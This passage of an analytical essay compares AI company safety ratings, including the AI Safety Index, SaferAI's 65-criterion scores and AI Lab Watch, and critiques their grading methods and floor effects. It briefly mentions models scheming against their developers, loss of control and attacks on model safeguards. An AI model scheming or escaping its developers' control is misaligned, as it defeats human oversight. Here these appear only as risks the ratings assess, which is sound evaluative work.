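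The headline findings moved less in that direction. Among those of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, that xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and that Mistral came "dead last". Places can exaggerate small differences. According to the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 scores, xAI, Z.ai and Meta held fourth, fifth and sixth place with 1.17, 1.12 and 1.10, so Meta could have gained two places with an improvement of less than a tenth of a point. (Its score actually rose by 0.22.)

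The Future of Life Institute openly hopes that companies will compete. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist on the 2024 panel, told the institute that such assessments could "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety* (2024) reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, hoped companies would treat the Index as universities treat the U.S. News rankings. An absolute scale is compatible with that hope, unless reviewers start adjusting grades to reward the top company.

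### Expert judgement and unstated standards

There are good reasons to let experts grade without a detailed rubric. One reviewer in July 2025 gave extra weight to how companies treat and govern risks, arguing that understanding a risk is "kind of moot" if nobody has the power to act on it. A checklist with equal weights would not have reflected that priority. In July 2026 several reviewers marked down companies that had scored well on public safety tests but had released products linked to serious harm, including alleged cases of self-harm and wrongful death. It's hard to see how a rubric written in advance could have specified how much to deduct.

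Experts can also expect more as models become more dangerous, without first revising a document. But if their standard isn't written down, outsiders can't tell whether a company's grade fell because the company got worse or because the experts became stricter.

Two reviewers may also hold different standards at the same time. Suppose they agree that a company tests its models seriously but can't show the models are safe. A reviewer who grades effort might give it a B, while one who grades results might give it a D. Their grades average to a C, which neither reviewer thought the company deserved.

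The July 2026 panel disagreed about governance at companies that disclose very little, with reviewers drawing different conclusions from the same lack of evidence. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there. Similarly, in July 2025 the panel used SaferAI's analysis to grade safety frameworks but reached different scores from SaferAI's. The Future of Life Institute attributes the difference to how its reviewers weighted the material.

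Small disagreements among reviewers can change a company's letter grade. At least four reviewers graded each domain in 2024. With four, replacing one with someone who grades a full letter lower would reduce every company's score in that domain by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04. OpenAI missed a C+ by about 0.02 in the July 2026 edition, for which two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined.

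Unstated standards are a bigger problem for the letter grades than for the ranking, because a reviewer who is equally strict with every company doesn't change their order. They also make it risky to compare domains, because different experts grade them. Existential safety had the lowest grades in July 2026. The panel's comments leave little doubt that the companies are badly prepared, but the gap between this domain and the others could partly be due to who graded it.

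The Future of Life Institute warned in July 2025 that flexible weights "may introduce inconsistencies", and in July 2026 it acknowledged a tension between experts' discretion and consistency across the panel. But it keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that they split between B and D. It could publish the highest and lowest grade each company received in each domain without naming the reviewers.

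## How criteria-based ratings score companies against a benchmark

SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria and publishes all 780 scores. For each one, Stelling and colleagues give the passages they relied on, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company can look up where it lost points. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index, by contrast, can give a company a C without anyone outside the panel learning why.

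### From a five-point scale to 65 criteria

SaferAI published its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale from 0 (no risk management) to 5 (strong risk management). They covered how companies identified risks, how much risk they would accept and what they did to reduce it. No company scored close to 5. SaferAI left out governance, meaning who makes and checks decisions about risk. Good governance helps in all the other areas, so counting it might have rewarded the same strength twice.

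The 65-criteria version followed in July 2025, when Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that even Anthropic was far from strong risk management. This version added governance and scored each company only on its safety framework, whereas the 2024 scores had drawn on anything a company published, including research papers and the reports that accompany new models. Stelling and colleagues narrowed the evidence partly because an outsider can't tell whether a company still follows a practice that its framework leaves out. Anthropic, for example, described in 2022 how its testers search for dangers that nobody has listed in advance, but its framework doesn't mention this. They also thought that counting every publication would favour large companies, which publish more.

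The change makes the two rounds hard to compare. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, according to a press report reproduced on Longterm Wiki, but their scores could have fallen partly because some research no longer counted.

The criteria now fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers how a company lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
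- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the company's risk tolerance and the measurements that would show whether it is staying within it. SaferAI wants these measurements in pairs. If a model reaches a certain level of capability, for example, the company's security must reach a matching level, or development stops.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against models that escape their developers' control, and checks that all of these keep working.
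- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

Stelling and colleagues call the benchmark behind the criteria aspirational. They score each criterion in one of seven steps:

| Score | What the framework contains |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention of the practice |
| 10% | A bare acknowledgement, with almost no detail |
| 25% | Some early thinking, with sparse detail |
| 50% | A structured approach with important gaps |
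| 75% | Substantial detail and only minor gaps |
| 90% | A comprehensive and apparently complete approach |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

The scale's steps are closer together near the ends because the scorers thought distinguishing silence from a passing mention mattered more than making fine distinctions in the middle. The scorers give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". On some criteria, a company can earn full marks by having outsiders verify its work, even if its own procedures are thin.

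One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, then two more checked that the scorers had treated the companies consistently. Stelling and colleagues admit that reasonable people could still disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, but readers can see the passage and decide for themselves.

A more serious limitation is that the scores measure whether a framework includes a practice, not whether the practice is any good. A company can score well for defining the point at which a model becomes dangerous, even if it sets that point too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company can also fail to follow its framework. xAI's framework committed it to sharing the results of its safety tests, but it released its Grok 4 model without a report on them.

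### One criterion worked through

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company has described the most risk it will accept in every area it covers. The company could give figures, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons and an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks, or describe a scenario it considers unacceptable.

Meta got the highest score, 75%, because it listed the catastrophic outcomes it must try to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI gave numbers (more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure) but got 50% because it set no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10%. It referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, and explicitly declined to set a tolerance for models that act against their developers'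 wishes.

Two companion criteria are stricter. The first requires companies to attach a probability to the harm, and none scored above 10% on it. OpenAI scored 10% for putting rough figures on severe harm (thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars), but it didn't say how likely such an outcome would have to be before it became unacceptable. The second requires companies to express severity and probability as numbers and multiply them, and all twelve scored zero.

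The three criteria count equally, so Meta's scores of 75%, 10% and 0% average 28% for defining its risk tolerance. That average makes up 80% of the score for setting a tolerance, which makes up 35% of the score for risk analysis and evaluation, which makes up 25% of the total. The criterion on which Meta scored 75% therefore counts for about 2.3% of the overall score (0.33 × 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.25).

This weight is small, but it matters when companies' scores are close. Meta leads Google DeepMind by only about a point overall, and its advantage on this criterion is worth 1.5 points. If Google DeepMind had written a list of unacceptable outcomes as good as Meta's, it would probably have scored higher overall.

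### The scores of the twelve frameworks

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
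| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

No company reaches 50% in any dimension. In July 2025, SaferAI rated the twelve companies between "weak" and "very weak", according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter.

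Some practices are missing at almost every company. Nine of the companies scored zero for looking for unknown risks, and the others scored at most 10%. No company promised to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. In this area, Stelling and colleagues found research plans but few safeguards that a company could put in place.

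Anthropic ranks first because of its governance score. OpenAI averages 33% on the other three dimensions and Anthropic 29%, so OpenAI would lead if SaferAI had continued to exclude governance. SaferAI's worry about double counting was reasonable, but it is also reasonable to include governance in order to know whether anyone at a company can stop a dangerous release.

G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. A framework written with SaferAI's advice should do well on SaferAI's criteria, so the ranking needn't mean that the scorers favoured G42. But it suggests that a company can raise its score considerably by learning what the scorers want to read, and the ratings don't measure whether its practices have improved as much as its document.

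Some of the documents have changed since they were scored. Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, so their scores don't reflect the February 2026 revision, in which Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development unilaterally. The scores also don't reflect the "tracked capability levels" that Google DeepMind added to its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) in April 2026.

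Stelling and colleagues did rescore Google DeepMind after an earlier revision, in September 2025. The company said the revision sharpened its definitions of critical capability levels, the points at which a model needs stronger protection. The scorers thought the definitions had become less precise and took points off. Google DeepMind had defined one level as a model that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice the rate of 2020–2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates". Both descriptions could be fair, because a definition can identify a more serious threat and still be harder to measure. But measurable definitions score higher under SaferAI's criteria.

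A company's score can also fall when its framework stays the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a July 2025 score sheet that uses SaferAI's criteria, gives Meta 90% for describing its risk tolerance and 36% for the whole dimension. The latest figures are 75% and 27%. Stelling and colleagues name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having revised their frameworks during the analysis. But the criterion changed from a tolerance for "most" risks in July 2025 to a tolerance for all of them. Although Stelling and colleagues say they keep their method fixed so that readers can track progress, small changes in wording, or in how strictly the scorers read a passage, can look like a change at the company.

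### How the peer ceiling works

To calculate the peer ceiling, the score of an imaginary company that has copied all its rivals' best practices, Stelling and colleagues take the highest score on each criterion and apply the usual weights. For risk identification it works like this:

| Part of the dimension (weight) | OpenAI | Meta | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known risks (40%) | 63% | 18% | 63% |
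| Looking for unknown risks (20%) | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Modelling how risks lead to harm (40%) | 18% | 41% | 49% |
| Whole dimension | 32% | 23% | 47% |

OpenAI has the best score for the dimension as a whole but is weak at modelling, where Meta leads. The ceiling for modelling is higher than Meta's score because it also counts high scores from companies that otherwise lag behind. Cohere, for example, came last overall but scored 75% for explaining how it prioritizes risks.

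| Dimension | Median | Best single company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues report the overall ceiling as both 51% and 54%, and 54% is correct. The 51% figure uses 28% as the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation, but 28% is OpenAI's score, the highest by a single company. The detailed scores give a ceiling of 23% for setting a risk tolerance and 48% for turning it into measurable thresholds. Weighted at 35% and 65%, these give 39% for the dimension, which brings the average of the four dimensions to 54%.

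A median of 18% could mean that companies aren't doing things they could do, or that SaferAI is asking for things nobody knows how to do. The ceiling, which is the score a company would get by copying everyone's best work, helps to separate these explanations. In governance, most of what SaferAI wants already exists at one company or another. OpenAI has a board committee that can reverse management's decisions about risk, Anthropic has an executive responsible for its safety framework, and Microsoft names the senior executives to whom it delegates risk decisions. A company without these could copy them. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, so part of the problem may be that the methods don't exist yet.

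But that explanation doesn't cover every low score in risk analysis, because a company doesn't need new science to tell the public how many deaths it would consider unacceptable.

The ceiling is made from absolute scores, but it is a relative measure because it depends on which companies SaferAI rates. Adding a company can raise the ceiling but never lower it. For example, G42 scored 90% on one criterion for having a management committee dedicated to AI risk, and the next best score was Meta's 25%. Without G42's committee, the ceiling would be about four points lower for governance and about one point lower overall.

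The ceiling may also overstate what the leading developers could do. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has the best score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but add that a company with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to carry them out. Also, no company has tried to keep all the best promises at once.

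### AI Lab Watch and the Transparency Index

AI Lab Watch (2025) was a one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman. He listed what AI companies should do to prevent extreme risks, estimated how much of it each company was doing, and weighted each criterion by its importance and by how much it could reveal. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. The site has not been maintained since September 2025.

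Stein-Perlman gave 27% of the weight to testing for dangerous capabilities and 21% to preparing for scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while working against them. Google DeepMind scored highest on preparing for scheming, with 8%. Someone who worried more about people using AI to make weapons could reasonably have chosen other weights.

On the site, Stein-Perlman called the scores and weights largely judgment calls and wrote, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". A reader commenting on the announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked why the project displayed so many numbers when its author had doubts about them. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers conveyed a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. Someone who had helped design the site added that readers could see from the numbers where the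 interesting differences were.

Another reader asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. At AI Lab Watch, 100% would mean that a company was doing everything on Stein-Perlman's list, but lower scores are hard to interpret. SaferAI's scores are clearer for a single criterion, because each step has a written description, but its overall score is also hard to interpret. A company could get 34% overall by doing a third of the practices perfectly and ignoring the rest, or by writing a few vague sentences about every practice. A score of 34% doesn't mean, in either rating, that a company has dealt with a third of the risk.

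*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, scores a company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what it discloses, with one point for each yes. The total is easy to explain, but a company that discloses almost enough to earn a point gets the same zero on that question as one that discloses nothing. Because the questions are about openness, a company can earn a point by publishing bad news about its model.

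For the 2025 edition, the researchers updated the questions, adding some about how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models. They contacted 23 companies and scored 13, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. Some companies may have become more secretive, but the two averages can't show how much because the researchers changed both the questions and the group of companies. They could measure the change by asking the companies in both editions the 2024 questions again.

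IBM scored 95 in 2025, far closer to full marks than any company has come in SaferAI's ratings. One likely reason is that companies have most of the information the Stanford researchers ask for and only need to publish it, while SaferAI also asks for risk estimates that no company has produced.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI places Meta just above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index have them the other way round.

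| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, latest scores | 20% | 21% | Safety frameworks |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 21% | 5% | Public information about what companies do |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | Policies, conduct, test results and company answers |
| AI Safety Index, safety frameworks only | C | C- | Mainly safety frameworks |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each rater counts, and AI Lab Watch's scores support this explanation. Google DeepMind leads Meta by about 16 points on AI Lab Watch. Nearly half of that lead comes from testing models for dangerous capabilities, where Google DeepMind scores 29% and Meta 1%, and another quarter comes from safety research. SaferAI gives no credit for published research, and it scores what companies promise to test, not the tests they have run.

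The AI Safety Index offers another check, because its panel grades safety frameworks separately. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported a C for Google DeepMind's framework and a C- for Meta's, a much smaller gap than in the overall scores. So most of Google DeepMind's lead seems to come from factors other than its framework. The panel still preferred Google DeepMind's framework, perhaps because it was grading newer documents or its reviewers had different priorities.

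In SaferAI's ratings, Meta and Google DeepMind have nearly the same overall score but differ widely on individual criteria. Meta does much better at describing how its models could cause a catastrophe (41% to 13%) and at looking for new risks after release (63% to 10%). Google DeepMind covers more of the known risks (43% to 18%) and has better safeguards against misuse (40% to 25%). Meta's lead in describing possible catastrophes adds 2.8 points to its overall score, and Google DeepMind's lead in covering known risks offsets 2.5 of those points.

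The gap has also narrowed to one point. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), another July 2025 sheet with SaferAI's criteria, Meta led Google DeepMind on that dimension by 33% to 17%. Google DeepMind revised its framework in the meantime, which may explain its improvement but not Meta's ten-point fall.

The order of the two companies also depends on weighting the four dimensions equally. If risk treatment counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead 22% to 21%.

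## What it means when every company gets a poor grade

No company has scored above a C+ overall in any edition of the AI Safety Index. The highest score from SaferAI is 34%, and the highest from AI Lab Watch in July 2025 was 27%. A reader might conclude that the whole industry is unsafe, or that the graders set standards no company could meet.

### The Index over four editions

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Best overall grade | Lowest overall grade | Best grade for existential safety |
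|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | C (2.13) | F (0.65) | D+ |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | 6 | C+ (2.64) | F (0.37) | D |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | D- (0.98) | D |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | C+ (2.66) | F (0.33) | D+ |

Anthropic came first each time. The July 2026 edition was the latest on the Future of Life Institute's home page in early December 2026. That edition's text differs from its table of grades in two places. The text gives OpenAI a C+ rather than the table's C, and it puts the upper limit for existential safety at C-, although no company in the table got more than a D+.

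Anthropic's rise from C to C+ in July 2025 may partly reflect changes in the grading. About two thirds of its overall gain came from the information-sharing domain, where its score went from 1.63 to 3.7. Its scores for risk assessment, current harms and existential safety all fell. Between the two grades, the Future of Life Institute had rewritten the information-sharing domain. It moved lobbying to another domain and started asking, for example, whether companies publish the standing instructions they give their models. In 2024 the institute had also lowered the grade for this domain by one step for companies that didn't engage with its survey. In later editions it made the survey an indicator and let the reviewers decide how much weight to give it.

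Anthropic's overall score has hardly changed since the December 2025 grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), but this is partly a coincidence. By July 2026, all six of its domain grades had changed. Four rose by a step, information sharing fell by a step and risk assessment fell by two, so the changes almost cancelled out.

### When rank and score move in opposite directions

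| Company | Rank, December 2025 | Rank, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 |
| xAI | 4 | 7 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 5 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Meta | 6 | 4 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 8 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
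| Alibaba Cloud | 8 | 6 | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |

The ranking alone doesn't show that the average score fell from 1.56 to 1.39. Seven of the eight companies scored lower than before, but only two of them fell in the ranking. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth place to sixth although its score fell, because xAI and DeepSeek lost about five times as much. Z.ai lost more than a fifth of its score but stayed fifth, because Meta overtook it and xAI dropped below it.

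It is harder to say whether the companies really got worse. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 in July 2025 to 1.02 in December, then fell to 0.47 the next July. It never answered the institute's survey in that time, and it seems unlikely that its precautions nearly tripled in quality within five months and then mostly disappeared.

Changes in the panel's membership may explain some of this. Only four reviewers (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) have served on all four panels. Not everyone grades every domain, so one departure can noticeably change a domain's average. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek each fell from a D to an F for governance. Governance is the domain in which reviewers disagreed about how to judge companies that disclose very little, so a new mix of reviewers could have lowered the grades without any change at the companies.

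New indicators can have the same effect. In July 2026 the institute added two to the current harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Meta's grade in that domain fell from D+ to D-, and one reviewer mentioned a jury's $375 million finding over children's safety. Meta may have become more careless, or the panel may have given more weight to a kind of failing that previously had no separate indicator.

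The institute could measure how much its panel has changed by asking the current reviewers to grade a few sheets from the previous edition. If they gave those sheets lower grades than the earlier panel did, the difference would come from the reviewers. Until the institute does something like this, a change of a tenth of a point or so is weak evidence about a company. The grades of xAI and DeepSeek fell enough to need an explanation, but their safety didn't necessarily deteriorate.

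### Four explanations for poor grades

Inadequate practice is only one reason why every company might do badly. The standard could be beyond anyone's reach, the companies could be hiding good work, or the graders could be too strict. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Practice is inadequate | Companies omit precautions that are known to be feasible |
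| The benchmark is out of reach | Companies that try hard still fail, and nobody knows how to pass |
| Evidence is undisclosed | Grades rise when companies reveal more about what they do |
| Graders are strict | Other qualified people give the same evidence higher grades |

More than one of these can be true, and the mix probably varies between companies and domains.

There is good evidence that the poor grades reflect inadequate practice, because companies are omitting things that they or their rivals have already done. In the July 2026 edition, no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model, although such trials are clearly possible. Meta reported one in 2024 in which 62 volunteers attempted cyberattacks with and without its model's help, and in July 2025 the panel praised Anthropic for testing whether its flagship model could help people make biological weapons.

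Publishing a whistleblowing policy is even easier and requires no scientific progress. By July 2025, only OpenAI had done so. A year later, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had also published its policy, which left seven of the nine companies without one.

The order in which companies do things can also be inadequate. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. It could have tested first, at the cost of some delay. (OpenAI at least disclosed this. No other company explained how its outside tests related to its internal use.)

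**The benchmark may be out of reach.** This explanation is most plausible for existential safety. Russell, the computer scientist on the panel, thinks current methods may never support the guarantees he wants. In *AI Safety Index Released*, Hardin (2024) quotes him as saying that nobody seems able to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety for systems trained as giant black boxes, and that the technology's current direction may be "a dead end".

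In the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, Russell says he wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he compares to the requirements for nuclear reactors. He adds that the companies admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. Those may not be annual figures, but even one in ten is ten million times his limit. A company's testing team is unlikely to close a gap that large, however diligent it is.

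But the difficulty of a perfect score doesn't explain why companies do so badly. On the 2024 scale, a C required only a strategy that would probably prevent a catastrophe, and no company got a C. Such a strategy may also be beyond current science, but the panel's grade would still be accurate. It would also be fair, because a company, unlike a student made to sit an impossible exam, can decide not to build a system that it doesn't know how to control.

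Whether companies can meet the standard therefore matters more for deciding what should happen next than for judging whether the grade is right. A poor grade might push companies to adopt some of the feasible precautions they are neglecting. But if nobody knows how to make the systems safe, telling companies to try harder won't give them what they need, which is either new science or a reason to stop.

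Companies can earn high grades in other domains. Anthropic earned an A- for both governance and information sharing in July 2025. SaferAI's peer ceiling is also highest for governance.

**Undisclosed evidence.** The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. If secrecy were the main cause of low grades, companies' grades should rise once they start answering its survey. The July 2026 results fit this, since Meta began answering and gained 0.22, while xAI stopped and lost 0.52. The previous round's results don't, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind started answering in December 2025 and gained 0.03 and 0.32, an average of about 0.18, while the five companies that hadn't changed whether they answered gained an average of 0.27. With so few companies, and with the reviewers changing too, these comparisons can't settle much, but they don't suggest that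 answering the survey greatly raises a company's grade.

Secrecy is an especially poor explanation for the leaders' grades. In July 2026, Anthropic got a B+ for information sharing but a D+ for existential safety, so the panel had plenty of information and was still unimpressed. A company with a convincing plan for controlling extremely capable AI would also have good reason to publish at least an outline.

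Secrecy might explain much of why DeepSeek and Mistral got poor grades, since they may have precautions that outsiders can't see. But companies can also hide bad news, so more disclosure could lower a grade as well as raise it. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists had revealed highly restrictive clauses that stopped people from criticizing the company.

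Direct tests of models avoid part of this problem. The research group FAR.AI attacked the safeguards of four companies' models under identical conditions and found large differences (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Tests like these don't depend on what a company says about itself, but they don't show who inside the company has the power to stop a release.

Some reviewers have strong views. Krueger, for example, called it "horrifying" that companies whose leaders predict AI could end humanity have no strategy to prevent that. Reviewers with such views might well set the boundary between a C and a D higher than a company's own risk managers would, and they might be right to do so.

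Other measures do produce better results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, reports that several leading models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety test. All the models tested did worse when people tried to get around their safeguards. But AILuminate measures how a model behaves, which is only a small part of what the panel grades, so the better ratings aren't much evidence that the panel is harsh. They do help show how much the panel expects, because the July 2026 reviewers regarded passing safety tests of this general kind as "basic functionality".

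The low scores from SaferAI and AI Lab Watch give some support to the panel's grades, but less than fully independent ratings would. All three raters focus mainly on extreme risks, and in its safety frameworks domain the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. Someone who disagrees with the panel's priorities will probably disagree with those of the other two raters as well.

The panel's own grades are better evidence that it isn't hopelessly strict. It has awarded As and Bs, and some of its July 2026 grades look generous by the scale it received in 2024. The institute could check more directly by adding to the grading sheets an invented company that takes every precaution the European Union's Code of Practice requires. If that company got a C, readers would learn that the panel expects more than compliance with the code. The institute could also give the sheets to people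 who manage risk in aviation or nuclear power. Their grades might be higher or lower, but they would find the same precautions missing, including uplift trials, which no company had run on its flagship model.

### Whether failing everyone is informative

A critic might say that grades are useless if every company fails. Nine Fs don't help a buyer choose between nine companies. A reader who wants to know whether the industry is safe may also learn nothing if the panel would have failed the companies regardless of what they did.

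The usual reply is that the failure of every company is itself a useful finding. If every well in a village fails an arsenic test, the test has still worked, because the villagers learn that none of the water is safe. Ranking the wells by percentile would not have told them this. Popham and Husek's advice to keep test questions that everyone answers alike is based on a similar idea.

When every company fails, the result is strong evidence of inadequate precautions only if the panel would probably have passed at least one company in an industry with adequate precautions. Suppose a reader thinks the industry's precautions are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. One panel would fail everyone 95% of the time if precautions were inadequate and 10% of the time if they were adequate. If that panel fails everyone, the reader should raise the probability of inadequacy from 50% to about 90%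 (0.95 ÷ 1.05). A stricter panel would also fail everyone 95% of the time if precautions were inadequate, but 90% of the time if they were adequate. If that panel fails everyone, the reader should raise the probability only to about 51% (0.95 ÷ 1.85).

A rater can make failing grades more informative by describing in advance what would earn a pass. The July 2026 edition's missing scale is a weakness because a critic can't check whether an adequate company would have done well. The critic's case is strongest for existential safety, where no company has ever got more than a D+ and readers have never seen what the panel would accept. It is weaker for governance and information sharing, where the same process has produced high grades.

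Another problem with the objection is that companies with poor grades can still differ in safety. A fixed scale can rank them if it distinguishes between levels of poor performance.

### The floor effect

A floor effect is the loss of information that occurs when most grades fall at the bottom of the scale. If a bad company gets the lowest mark, a worse one can only get the same mark, so the grades don't show the difference between them.

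In July 2026, six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety. They included Meta, whose safety framework now has provisions on losing control of its models; Z.ai, which has taken some steps to limit threats from models used inside the company; and Mistral, whose leaders play down, and sometimes dismiss, the risks of advanced AI. The institute describes these differences in its comments, but the grades don't reflect them.

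The American grade-point scale makes this worse. An overall F covers every score from 0 to 0.69, while the grades just above it each cover only 0.3 or 0.4 points. A company could rise from 0 to 0.69, a gain equal to the gap between Google DeepMind and Meta in July 2026, and still have an F.

Publishing the numbers as well as the letters helps a little. In 2024, three companies got an F for existential safety, with scores of 0 for Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), 0.17 for Meta and 0.35 for xAI. The differences may mostly reflect how many reviewers thought a company deserved more than an F, rather than how much each company had done. An individual reviewer can give an F, worth 0, or a D-, worth 0.7, but nothing in between. If four people grade a company, one D- and three Fs average 0.175, while two of each average 0.35.

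Having a lowest possible grade also makes further decline hard to see. In December 2025, DeepSeek already had an F for both its safety framework and existential safety, so it had few points left to lose in either. Most of any later fall in its overall score had to come from the other four domains, however badly it behaved in these two. If more companies reach the lowest grade, the average score will become less sensitive to further neglect.

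The easiest remedy is to publish the numerical score for every domain, as the institute did in 2024 and July 2025. In July 2026 it gave only letters for the domains. Scores would separate companies on which reviewers disagreed, but not companies that every reviewer gave an F.

To tell poorly graded companies apart, reviewers need finer levels at the bottom, as SaferAI's scale already has. The Index could divide its F for existential safety into three levels: one for companies whose leaders dismiss the risk, one for those that acknowledge it without acting, and one for those that have taken a few useful steps but have no strategy. Mistral would probably land on the lowest level, and Meta and Z.ai on the highest. The institute could still call all three levels an F, so that nobody mistakes a few useful steps for adequate preparation.

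Another option is to add easier indicators, such as whether a named person is responsible for preparing for extreme risks. These would help to tell weak companies apart, just as a few easy questions help in an exam that most students fail. But if reviewers gave them as much weight as the hard ones, every company's grade could rise without any company becoming safer. The institute could avoid this by using the easy indicators only to decide between levels of F.

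Finer grades also require more evidence. If a company publishes almost nothing, a reviewer can't sensibly choose between three kinds of F and would end up grading the quality of its few public statements. It would be more honest to give such a company an F marked "insufficient evidence" than a more precise grade.

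## Defining adequate risk management when experts disagree

A scale with several levels of F can show which company is furthest behind, but someone still has to set the pass mark. A rater could base it on what other dangerous industries do, on what AI experts agree companies should do, or on how much risk society will accept.

### Practices borrowed from other industries

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, adapted practices from aviation, nuclear power, finance and other industries for AI companies. They did the work at SaferAI, and their framework has the same four parts as its ratings:

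- Risk identification. Nuclear engineers draw event trees, which follow a fault forward to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which work back from an accident to its possible causes. An AI company would map in the same way how, say, a criminal group could use a model to find weaknesses in software.
- Risk analysis and evaluation. The starting point is a stated risk tolerance, as in aviation.
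- Risk treatment. Once a model is capable of serious harm, the company needs positive evidence that the model won't cause it.
- Risk governance. Each risk has a named owner among the senior managers. A chief risk officer challenges their decisions without making them, and internal auditors report to a committee of the board.

These industries learned much of what they know from accidents and scandals. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published safety goals in 1983, four years after the Three Mile Island accident, and Congress tightened the rules on audit committees in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. AI companies have no such history of the disasters that worry safety raters most. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) raises a similar problem with AI systems that take over emergency decisions, such as how to avoid a collision, because there is no accident record for deriving an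 acceptable failure rate.

The lack of accidents matters less for governance, because a company can appoint an auditor who reports to the board even if nobody knows how often AI models cause disasters.

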